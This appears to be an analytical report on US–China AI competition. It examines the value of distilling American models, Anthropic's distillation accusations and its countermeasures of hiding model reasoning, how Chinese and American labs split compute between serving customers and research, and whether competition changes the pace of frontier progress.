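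The lag formula assumes that both sides use the same algorithms, so it does not measure what Chinese laboratories gain by copying methods. A Chinese laboratory that had to discover each method for itself could be much more than 13 months behind. IFP has therefore estimated only the value of distillation, which is one part of fast following.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a similar estimate in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article puts the gap at three to six months, and Khan thinks it could almost double without distillation. His estimate may not be independent, because he has also worked with IFP. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an IFP report, recommends that US agencies and Congress help companies counter distillation.

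### The accusations and the answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, which mainly targeted agentic coding and tool use. If each exchange contained around 10,000 tokens, as Nathan Lambert of Interconnects suggests, MiniMax collected some 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which, if true, means MiniMax evidently considered the newer model's answers more useful.

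Anthropic's report of 10 September made larger claims. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven companies, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, and gives totals for four:

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
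| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

Alibaba's campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks, according to ChinaTalk, while Xiaomi collected programming sessions. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that Alibaba used Claude for wider AI research, including work on reinforcement learning and model design. Alibaba would then be benefiting from Claude as a research tool as well as a source of training data.

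Anthropic had given a much lower figure for Alibaba in June. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic, in a letter to two senators, counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, there were at least 122 million more exchanges in the eight weeks to the end of July. That is an average of about 2.2 million a day, which is consistent with the reported peak of almost 3 million.

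Outsiders cannot check these attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The FBI and two other American security agencies made similar accusations against six named Chinese companies on 8 September, but Exame does not report what evidence they had. The White House has claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data illicitly obtained from American laboratories, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but they may have learned this from the large amount of text from both on the public internet.

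*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when it published the article. Anthropic named SenseTime itself less than three months later. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny owing their progress to distillation.

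Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also correctly calls the technique widely accepted. American companies routinely use it on their own models. Anthropic objects to others using it to copy Claude without permission, which its terms of service forbid. The charge of hypocrisy is harder to answer, because Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models (Fortune, 2026).

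### What distillation cannot supply

The number of exchanges shows how much data a company collected, but not how much its model learned. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the benefits are "jagged". A laboratory with no training programme for some skill can improve greatly at it by distilling a little data from the leader. Elsewhere the gain may be small, and much of the traffic is routine work such as refining data the laboratory already has.

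Reinforcement learning is the part of a laboratory's own training that distillation is least able to replace. A model that imitates good solutions is trained on few examples of the mistakes it will make itself, so it gets little practice in recovering from them, whereas in reinforcement learning it practises on its own attempts. Ho therefore expects followers to need their own environments and large training runs even if they distil heavily. A stronger model can help by grading the attempts, but the follower still has to generate them on its own chips.

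Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which the company says it improved through post-training alone, fits this account, although Zhipu is describing its own work and would be unlikely to disclose any distillation. Lambert observes that nobody can simply "distill" environments or the systems that run them at scale. He thinks the largest reason Chinese models stay close is that American laboratories test new models for months before release, while Zhipu probably takes only days. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly calls distilled data an excellent starting point for training a model to reason, but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan also told Congress that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent.

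These sceptics mostly reject the claim that Chinese progress depends on distillation. IFP's estimate is compatible with their view, because even with a fourfold gain, Chinese laboratories would still have to train very good models themselves.

### Hidden reasoning and the nine-month forecast

Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part of an answer when the final result is a single number. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. According to Hindustan Times, the measures might reduce the company's revenue by 5 to 7%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

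Even a 99% cut may leave a useful amount of data. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, or about 15 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens per exchange, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. After a 90% cut, Alibaba would still have more exchanges than Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February. The remaining data should be less useful without the reasoning, but a small amount of good data can still be very useful. Anthropic can count only the activity it detects, so the true cut may be smaller, and it expects distillers to find ways round the new measures.

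Hiding a model's reasoning protects coding less than some other skills. When Claude works on a program, the customer still receives the code and can see each action the model takes. A Chinese laboratory can test the code, train on what works and add its own reinforcement learning. Coding is also where Chinese models are closest to American ones. CNAS notes that once one laboratory has distilled a skill into an open-weight model, other Chinese laboratories can learn it from that model without using an American one.

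The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware suggested in November 2026 is a forecast, and the article does not explain how it was calculated. It is plausible on IFP's figures. Chinese laboratories would have lost about 2.5 of the 6.5 months they gain from distillation, and losing all 6.5 would eventually bring the lag to 13 months. The new export rules are also expected to lengthen the lag, so a longer lag would not by itself show that hiding reasoning works.

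Chinese laboratories keep the data they have already collected from American models, so a model released in late 2026 may still be trained on months of it. Models trained mostly after the summer of 2026 will therefore be a better test of how much these laboratories gain from following American ones than any model now available. The Information has reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that DeepSeek is already struggling with the loss of visible reasoning.

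### What American laboratories learn from Chinese ones

American laboratories also learn from Chinese ones, for example from DeepSeek's published methods for using less memory and making reinforcement learning cheaper. Ho has heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained its models on DeepSeek data, though he treats such evidence cautiously.

Chinese laboratories gain more from this exchange than American ones do. ChinaTalk considers American innovations far more numerous than Chinese ones, and distillation is most useful to whoever has the weaker model. But because American laboratories also copy Chinese ones, copied methods alone are unlikely to cancel a tenfold compute gap. Ho cites related economic research, which found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. He doubts that effects of this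 size could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

### American policy on distillation

On 23 April 2026 the White House science office described Chinese distillation in a memorandum as deliberate and "industrial-scale", and promised to help companies defend themselves against it. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which, if enacted, would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. Fudan University reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also set up a way to coordinate their defences. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation.

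Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, propose adding the companies to the Entity List and sanctioning them for stealing trade secrets. They concede that treating a model's answers as a trade secret would be a new interpretation of the law, and that how much capability is transferred is "unclear and disputed". They argue that penalties make sense even on a low estimate of the transfer, because distillation currently costs the companies very little compared with what they gain.

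A law against distillation itself would also affect ordinary customers. OpenAI and Google Cloud sell tools for distilling their models, and the Allen Institute openly used distillation to build Olmo 3. CNAS avoids this problem by defining the offence as unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. Under that definition, a Chinese laboratory could still legally learn from an American open-weight model whose licence allows it.

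## Whether Chinese laboratories favour near-term revenue over long-term research

To pass the leader, a follower has to find new methods itself. A common view is that Chinese laboratories spend too little on this because they are busy serving customers and improving their current models, while American laboratories can support research that may take years to produce results.

### What the claim is

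The claim is that Chinese laboratories put a larger share of their compute and staff than US laboratories do into delivery, which means serving customers and improving current products. That leaves a smaller share for exploratory research, meaning work on new methods that will probably fail and, if they work, would improve only later models.

Chinese laboratories almost certainly do less research in total, but that does not mean they give it lower priority. If an American laboratory has 16 times as much compute as a Chinese one, and each uses 60% of its compute for research, the American laboratory does 16 times as much research even though their priorities are the same.

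It is also different from saying that the Chinese government would rather spread AI through the economy than build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The country's laboratories can have different goals from the government's.

### The AGI-Next summit

The best-known statement of the claim that Chinese laboratories favour near-term revenue over long-term research comes from a Chinese researcher. On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged English translation of the proceedings.

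Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, told a moderator there was a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and called that estimate very optimistic. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, whereas at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

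Lin was in a position to know how Alibaba used its chips, but he gave no figures and was describing the American laboratories from outside. He later left Alibaba, reportedly after a disagreement about how hard to push for revenue, so he may not have been a neutral judge of the delivery work.

His talk earlier that day included examples of delivery work. Phone makers had told the Qwen team that its 7-billion-parameter model was too big and its 1.8-billion-parameter model too small, so the team made one in between. Alibaba's cloud customers also wanted guardrails (filters for unsafe content) and other supporting models. An accountant would count training a model for a phone maker as research and development, but it is still delivery. The team originally made the smallest Qwen model for its own experiments, because it lacked the compute to run them all at 7 billion parameters.

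Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought it quite likely that a Chinese laboratory would lead in AI, but he worried about which problems people choose. He said Chinese teams can usually reproduce a method within months once somebody has shown that it works, but few will take on long-term memory or continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning after training), because nobody knows whether these can be done. He also said that American laboratories may differ more from one another than from Chinese ones, and that part of the difference between the two countries may exist because Chinese laboratories started about a year after OpenAI.

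Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, warned that Chinese successes with open models could be misleading because most American models are closed. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that the gap "might still be widening". Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) has the milder "may not have narrowed". Tang suggested that the government could help free people like Lin from delivery work to give them more time for real innovation.

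The speakers had some reason to stress what they lacked. The moderator closed the panel by appealing for more capital and compute for Chinese AI.

### How four companies divide their compute

Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish detailed accounts before they listed in January 2026, so the claim can be checked for these two Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI took its figures for them from their prospectuses and its figures for Anthropic from press reports. It has also estimated OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. The table separates compute for research and development (R&D) from compute for inference.

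| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Zhipu, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

If delivery meant only running models for customers, these figures would contradict the claim, because both Chinese companies put a larger share of their compute into R&D than either American company did.

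Zhipu's 95% is too high for a fair comparison, though. Its cloud services brought in only 15.2% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026). Most of the rest came from models installed on customers' own machines, and Zhipu's accounts do not include the cost of running those. MiniMax is a better test because it mostly runs the models for its users itself. It had more than 212 million users in the first nine months of 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*.

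The American figures are less reliable than the Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference costs from a reported profit margin, and it based its OpenAI figures on documents from September 2024 that included projections for the last quarter of that year. The OpenAI figures also exclude what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Including that spending would lower OpenAI's R&D share and further weaken the claim that Chinese laboratories favour near-term revenue.

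### What changed in 2026

All this dates from a time when the two Chinese companies had few paying customers. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's revenue nearly quadrupled to $117 million and Zhipu's grew fivefold to 954 million yuan (about $140 million). They spent a growing share of their money on serving those customers.

MiniMax spent $95.8 million on providing its services (its cost of sales), according to *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (卜, 2026). MiniMax (2026) reports R&D spending of $296.9 million and attributes the increase in that spending mainly to cloud services for training. Cost of sales was therefore 24% of the two combined, up from 18% a year earlier. At Zhipu, the same share rose from about 6% to 25%.

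Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic, by contrast, used at most 27% of its compute spending to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, although its revenue had grown 14-fold. Free access took up to another 7%, and at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

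By mid-2026, all three companies were spending roughly a quarter on paying customers. The comparison is loose because the Chinese figures include salaries and other costs as well as compute. China Innovation Watch reports that compute made up about 70% of Zhipu's R&D spending in early 2025. If that was still true a year later and Zhipu's cost of sales was entirely compute, serving customers used 32% of its compute. That is slightly more than at Anthropic, but far below the "vast majority" that Lin described at Alibaba.

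Even so, Zhipu may be moving towards Lin's description. It says that its token traffic has grown more than 40-fold since the start of 2026, while its cost per token has fallen by 80%. If both figures are right, the total cost of serving its customers has risen at least eightfold. If demand keeps growing at close to that rate, Zhipu will have to find many more chips, take them from research or turn customers away.

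### Why R&D spending is not the same as exploratory research

The accounts do not say what the R&D compute was for. One part is easy to identify, which is the final training run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its cost from the number of calculations that each model's training took:

cost = calculations ÷ (calculations per chip-hour at full speed × share of full speed achieved) × price per chip-hour

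They added up the cost of the final training runs for all the models a company released over a year, then compared the total with its R&D compute spending over a year that began and ended three months earlier, since companies pay for training before they release a model. Final training runs came to 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which made up about 40% of its training total. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's figure would be about 12%.

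A laboratory that only copied others should need few experiments and could put most of its R&D compute into final runs. Neither Chinese company divides its compute that way. Denain and Wu think MiniMax's higher share for final runs might reflect some saving from copying, but they do not draw a firm conclusion because they have estimates for only three companies, with wide margins of error.

However, the remaining 77% to 90% includes more than exploratory research. It also covers small trial runs to check a design before a large one, producing artificial training data, and training models that the company never released. A laboratory could use all of it to make the next version slightly better at programming. Zhipu's post-training work on GLM-5.3 was mostly of this kind.

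Press reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending listed $3 billion for training and, separately, $1 billion for research, an expense the company had spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes the company spread it over two years and so counts $2 billion for research, or 29% of OpenAI's compute that year. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, and there is no similar figure for any Chinese laboratory.

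The claim therefore fails for MiniMax and Zhipu if delivery means serving customers, but the part about exploratory research remains untested. The part about staff is also untested, because Epoch AI's breakdown gives only total staff costs for each Chinese company.

The figures also don't cover Alibaba, the company Lin was talking about, or ByteDance and Tencent. Delivery may well be a heavier burden for such firms than for the start-ups. Zhao (2026) notes in *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has been free since its launch. Free users need chips just as paying ones do. Lin could be right about Alibaba even though his description does not fit the start-ups.

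### Laboratories that do not fit

DeepSeek is the clearest Chinese exception. A hedge fund paid for its early models, and at AGI-Next, Yao praised it for caring more about what was the right thing to do than about benchmark scores.

Moonshot has taken technical risks too. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, told the summit that the company had trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with Muon, a newer method of adjusting a model's weights. Muon doubled what the model learned from each token but made training unstable, so Moonshot had to develop a fix. The company has also developed a replacement for the standard attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones) and says the replacement is six to ten times faster. This is real research on methods, although its main purpose is to get the same result from fewer chips.

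Even Zhipu began by taking a risk. Tang said that in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, his laboratory stopped work on graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, two fields in which it was doing well internationally, to concentrate on large models. Zhipu's big bet in 2025 was coding, a safer choice because it already had paying customers.

American laboratories also care about revenue. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, before its listing in November. OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a listing, but has postponed it until 2027. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 partly because of market pressure, since a larger effort would have taken longer. Yao still considered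 OpenAI the company most likely to find the next major method, but he thought commercial work had weakened its ability to innovate.

For Anthropic, some of the same work serves both revenue and long-term research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. A model that writes good software can be sold to programmers and also speed up Anthropic's own research.

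A better sign of a laboratory's priorities is how it divides its compute when it cannot meet demand. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it can supply, yet it kept about two-thirds for its own use, giving up some revenue. Zhipu made a similar choice. It admits that shortages at busy times have harmed its service, as Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* reports, yet it spent three times as much on R&D as on serving customers.

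### Chips, money or research culture

If some Chinese laboratories do put serving customers ahead of research, the simplest explanation is a shortage of chips. Suppose two laboratories each need 8,000 chips to serve their customers, but one has 10,000 chips and the other has 100,000. Serving customers takes 80% of the first laboratory's chips and 8% of the second's, even if both want to do as much research as possible.

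American laboratories also have far more business, which weakens this example. Lin himself said, in Geopolitechs' version, that American customers were using coding models on a scale not yet seen in China. MiniMax and Zhipu were also short of chips in 2025, yet they gave most of the chips they had to R&D. A shortage makes it harder to choose between customers and research, but it does not determine which one a laboratory favours.

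Lack of money is another possible cause. Zhao reports that American AI start-ups received $109.1 billion in private investment in 2024 and Chinese ones $9.3 billion. Chinese customers also spend less on software, about $84 per worker compared with about $2,284 in the United States. A laboratory that cannot raise enough from investors has to earn money soon, and if each customer pays little, it needs many customers. Yao said that many Chinese teams look for customers abroad for this reason, and MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026.

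But weak spending can also leave a laboratory with less to deliver. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent more than eight times its revenue on R&D, which it could do only because investors funded it. Listing made it even easier to raise money, at least for a while. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reports that Zhipu's market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion) in June 2026. At that price, selling 1% of the company would have raised more than twice as much as its public offering did in January. The shares then lost nearly half their value.

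Zhipu and MiniMax are also preparing to list in mainland China, partly to pay for computing power and training, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). MiniMax had $1.32 billion at the end of June, enough to cover a little over two years of losses at the rate of the previous six months. That gives it good reason to avoid research that might take longer. By comparison, Zvi puts Anthropic's reserves at $131 billion.

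Research culture is the hardest explanation to test. Lin told the summit that rich Americans kept investing in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, and that rich people in China would have preferred something safer. Yao thought Chinese laboratories paid too much attention to rankings. Both men know the field well, but these are impressions, and both connected them with business conditions. A researcher who picks a safe problem because the employer may run out of money is responding to a lack of capital, though outsiders may see a cautious research culture.

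Changes in the supply of chips and money could help to separate these explanations:

- **Chips.** The American rule of November 2026 on renting computing power abroad should reduce some laboratories' supply without directly affecting their cash. If chips are what matters, those laboratories should cut exploratory work first and go back to it when they get more compute.
- **Money.** DeepSeek's new investors can give it cash, but it may not be able to buy many more of the best chips. If it nevertheless starts more long-term projects, money was part of what held it back. ByteDance and Alibaba, which can pay for research out of other businesses, should also explore more than start-ups do.
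- **Culture.** If habit is the main cause, laboratories will stay with proven methods even after they have enough chips and money. American laboratories with small budgets would be a useful comparison, since they face a similar shortage in a different culture.

All of these tests require a measure of exploratory research. Companies do not publish one, so outsiders would have to use a proxy, such as the number of new methods a laboratory introduces that others later adopt.

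For now, a shortage of chips explains Chinese laboratories' research priorities better than culture does. DeepSeek and Moonshot recruit from the same universities as their Chinese competitors, yet they try unproven designs. Much of what they have invented saves memory or computation, as one would expect from laboratories short of chips. Culture may still matter for problems such as continual learning, where success would not make the next model cheaper to run.

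### Whether China is trying to build general AI

Some writers go further and argue that the two countries have different goals in AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese companies as "playing a different game", competing on efficiency, adoption, and the use of AI in physical products such as cars, phones and robots. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in science, manufacturing, education and health care. Zhao cites figures showing that 67% of Chinese industrial firms use AI in production, compared with 34% of similar American firms.

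However, Brookings attributes much of this to export controls and smaller budgets, and Zhao to scarce capital and customers who expect AI to be free. A country that badly wanted AGI but could not get enough chips would also work on efficiency and look for uses for the models it had. Chinese companies' present behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what they would do with American resources.

Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip are more informative, because Washington had already allowed the sales and the Chinese government had a choice. A government determined to reach AGI as soon as possible would probably have let its laboratories buy the chips, but one that wanted to reach AGI eventually without depending on the United States might have limited imports, as Beijing did.

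Analysts draw different conclusions from China's latest Five-Year Plan. Brookings stresses that it makes "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles, a target industry. Epoch AI sees signs in it that China may be turning towards a larger build-up of compute for AGI. Both readings could be right, since a government can promote robots and general AI at once. Public spending on each would be better evidence of which matters more to the government.

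Brookings also says that Chinese companies talk less about AGI than American ones, and names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. Other exceptions include MiniMax, which says in its financial results that it aims to achieve AGI, and Tang and Yang, who both spoke at AGI-Next about pursuing it.

Chinese laboratories do not necessarily mean the same thing by AGI as American ones do. Lin told the panel that what people call AGI is really about solving the rare problems for which a user can find no help anywhere else. By that definition, a company can work towards AGI by making its product useful to more people, which makes product work hard to distinguish from long-term research. Wu's position is also mixed. He reportedly wants more revenue from Qwen, but he also plans far more data centres than a company would need if it had given up on large-scale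 AI.

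## Whether the difference changes the pace of progress

If Chinese laboratories do put delivery ahead of exploratory research, that could slow their own progress, the world frontier, or both. American laboratories have built every model at the frontier since 2023, so Chinese priorities can affect the frontier's pace only indirectly, through the methods that Chinese laboratories publish and the competition they create. The effect on Chinese laboratories' own progress is more direct.

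The lag formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. By the earlier estimate, Zhipu used about 32% of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026. Moving all of that to research would have increased its research compute 1.47-fold. At 15-fold yearly growth, this equals ln 1.47 ÷ ln 15 = 0.14 years, or 1.7 months. Lin Junyang said that delivery took the "vast majority" of compute at Alibaba. If that share was 80%, moving it all to research would have increased research compute fivefold, a gain of about seven months. The calculation assumes that only research compute matters and ignores the lost revenue. On these figures, priorities explain little of Zhipu's lag but could explain much of Alibaba's.

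The case that priorities also decide who leads has four steps:

1. New paradigms, meaning methods that open up a new way of improving models, come from exploratory research.
2. Exploratory research needs spare compute.
3. Delivery uses up the spare compute.
4. Laboratories committed to delivery therefore follow and do not lead.

Even if all four are right, the frontier moves more slowly only if Chinese laboratories would otherwise have found something that American ones missed.

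### Where the major methods came from

Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017. Earlier language models, such as long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), read a text one token at a time and carried forward a summary of it. A Transformer relates tokens to one another directly and processes a whole training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the Transformer was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

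Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to small training runs, that predict how a model will improve with more parameters, data and compute. They let a developer plan an expensive run before paying for it. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, so they can do better by generating more tokens.

DeepSeek's best-known inventions are multi-head latent attention (MLA) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). MLA shrinks a model's cache of intermediate results by storing a much shorter list of numbers for each token and reconstructing the rest when needed. The same memory can then hold longer texts or serve more customers.

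GRPO is a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. Older methods often trained a second model to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If one of four answers is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.7, and each wrong answer gets −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

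The American inventions opened up new ways of improving models, while DeepSeek's made existing ones cheaper. That fits the first premise, although a few famous examples are a selective sample. They also count against the conclusion, because Google and OpenAI both had customers to serve. OpenAI released o1 in a year when it spent about a quarter of its compute on inference. MLA also shows that the need to serve customers can prompt an invention, since it saves memory, which is one of the main limits on how many customers a chip can serve.

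### How much compute exploratory research needs

The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on just one machine with eight graphics processors, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and calculated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. About half could have been developed on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and their inventors only had to check that they worked on many chips.

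Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the rate at which rival countries improve their algorithms. However, among new methods that need a significant amount of computation, the amount needed has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That is still well within reach of a company that can rent 300 servers in Malaysia, as one group of Chinese engineers did.

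Barnett's figures cover only the experiments reported in successful papers, not the failures before them or the later work of confirming that a method works at scale. The catalogue also excludes post-training, and therefore reasoning models, and anything that closed laboratories kept secret. Ho accepts that the great inventions may not have needed much compute, but still thinks it significant that compute-rich laboratories made them. These laboratories may have made them because they can afford to hire the best researchers, in which case money matters more than spare chips.

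Scaling laws are a better argument that spare compute helps research. In 2020, OpenAI advised developers to increase data more slowly than parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that OpenAI's mistake was partly due to the small size of its experiments. The two recipes work about equally well in the range OpenAI tested and diverge only in larger models, so a laboratory limited to small runs could have missed the difference.

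Gundlach and colleagues also tested whether a method's value depends on scale. They trained LSTMs and modern Transformers of various sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

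If that is right, the largest inventions help most where compute is plentiful, and a small lab may not notice how good a new method is. But the largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Many smaller improvements made since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested.

The second premise is therefore weak for having an idea and stronger for recognising that it is a major one.

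### Whether scarcity makes laboratories more inventive

A shortage of chips may also have the opposite effect. Lin said at AGI-Next, in Geopolitechs' translation, that rich labs can waste chips while poor ones have to improve their algorithms and infrastructure together. DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training it with the 30.8 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, on better chips. DeepSeek-V3 also scores higher on Epoch's index, 133.1 to 129.0.

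This overstates the effect of scarcity. DeepSeek released V3 five months after Llama 3.1 and could use what other laboratories had learned by then. V3 also has a mixture-of-experts design, which Google had used years before, and activates only 37 billion parameters for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. The figure of 2.8 million hours, which some people doubt, covers only V3's training, not the research that preceded it.

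Ho expects the laboratories with more compute for experiments and more money for salaries to innovate faster. He adds that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Ho's argument and Lin's example can both be right, because his argument concerns the rate of invention and Lin's example mainly concerns its direction. A laboratory short of memory will look for ways to save memory, and Barnett likewise expects researchers under tight limits to favour methods that need little compute to develop. Rivals can usually adopt such methods, as they can other gains in efficiency.

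### When customers pay for research

A chip being used to serve customers is unavailable for research, but revenue from those customers may pay for more chips over a year. For example, a laboratory with 100 chips might use 30 to serve customers, leaving 70 for research. If those 30 earn enough to rent another 60, the laboratory will have 130 for research the following year, compared with 100 if it had served no customers.

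Anthropic's accounts show that the share of its compute spending used to serve paying customers fell even as its revenue grew rapidly. Serving customers did not displace research, although investors also paid for part of the growth.

Chinese laboratories cannot always turn revenue into chips in this way. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Where the supply of chips is fixed, each new customer does take capacity away from research. The third premise is therefore more accurate for China than for the United States, because of the supply of chips rather than any difference in what the laboratories value.

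Customers also show a laboratory what to work on. Lin told the summit that he admired how closely Anthropic worked with business clients, and that conversations with them had led it into finance. Yao Shunyu gave an example of why such clients pay for the best model. If a top model gets nine of an engineer's ten tasks right and a weaker one gets five, the time spent fixing the weaker model's extra mistakes soon costs more than the better model. A laboratory can therefore earn more from coding by advancing the frontier. This is less true of chatbots, whose users seldom need advanced mathematics. Because customers don't ask for products they cannot yet imagine, their feedback may also be a poor guide to unproven methods.

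### What Chinese competition does to American laboratories

Chinese models might speed up American AI progress by making laboratories hurry. The best-documented case is OpenAI's response to DeepSeek-R1. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) reproduces a post of 28 January 2025 in which Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised to "pull up some releases". He added that OpenAI would mostly keep to its research plans, and that having more computing power was more important than ever.

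OpenAI released o3-mini three days later. That is too little time to develop a model, so at most OpenAI brought forward a launch that was nearly ready. It had announced the full o3 in December but did not release it to customers until 16 April. Altman may have moved some release dates, but there is no evidence that R1 led OpenAI to develop a better model sooner.

R1 had a clearer effect on what OpenAI said about open weights. According to Pastor, a writer for Xataka, Altman conceded in an online question session after the launch of o3-mini that OpenAI had lost some of its lead. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he thought the company needed a new open-source strategy. A specialist quoted by Fortune (2025) doubted that this plan was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek. OpenAI published gpt-oss six months later, but it was well below the company's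 best model.

Chinese competition could also slow progress at the frontier by forcing down prices and leaving American companies with less money for research. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna sharply while DeepSeek was selling a similar model for less. But American laboratories also compete with one another on price, and there is no evidence that Chinese prices have reduced any American company's research budget. Anthropic's revenue and research spending both rose steeply.

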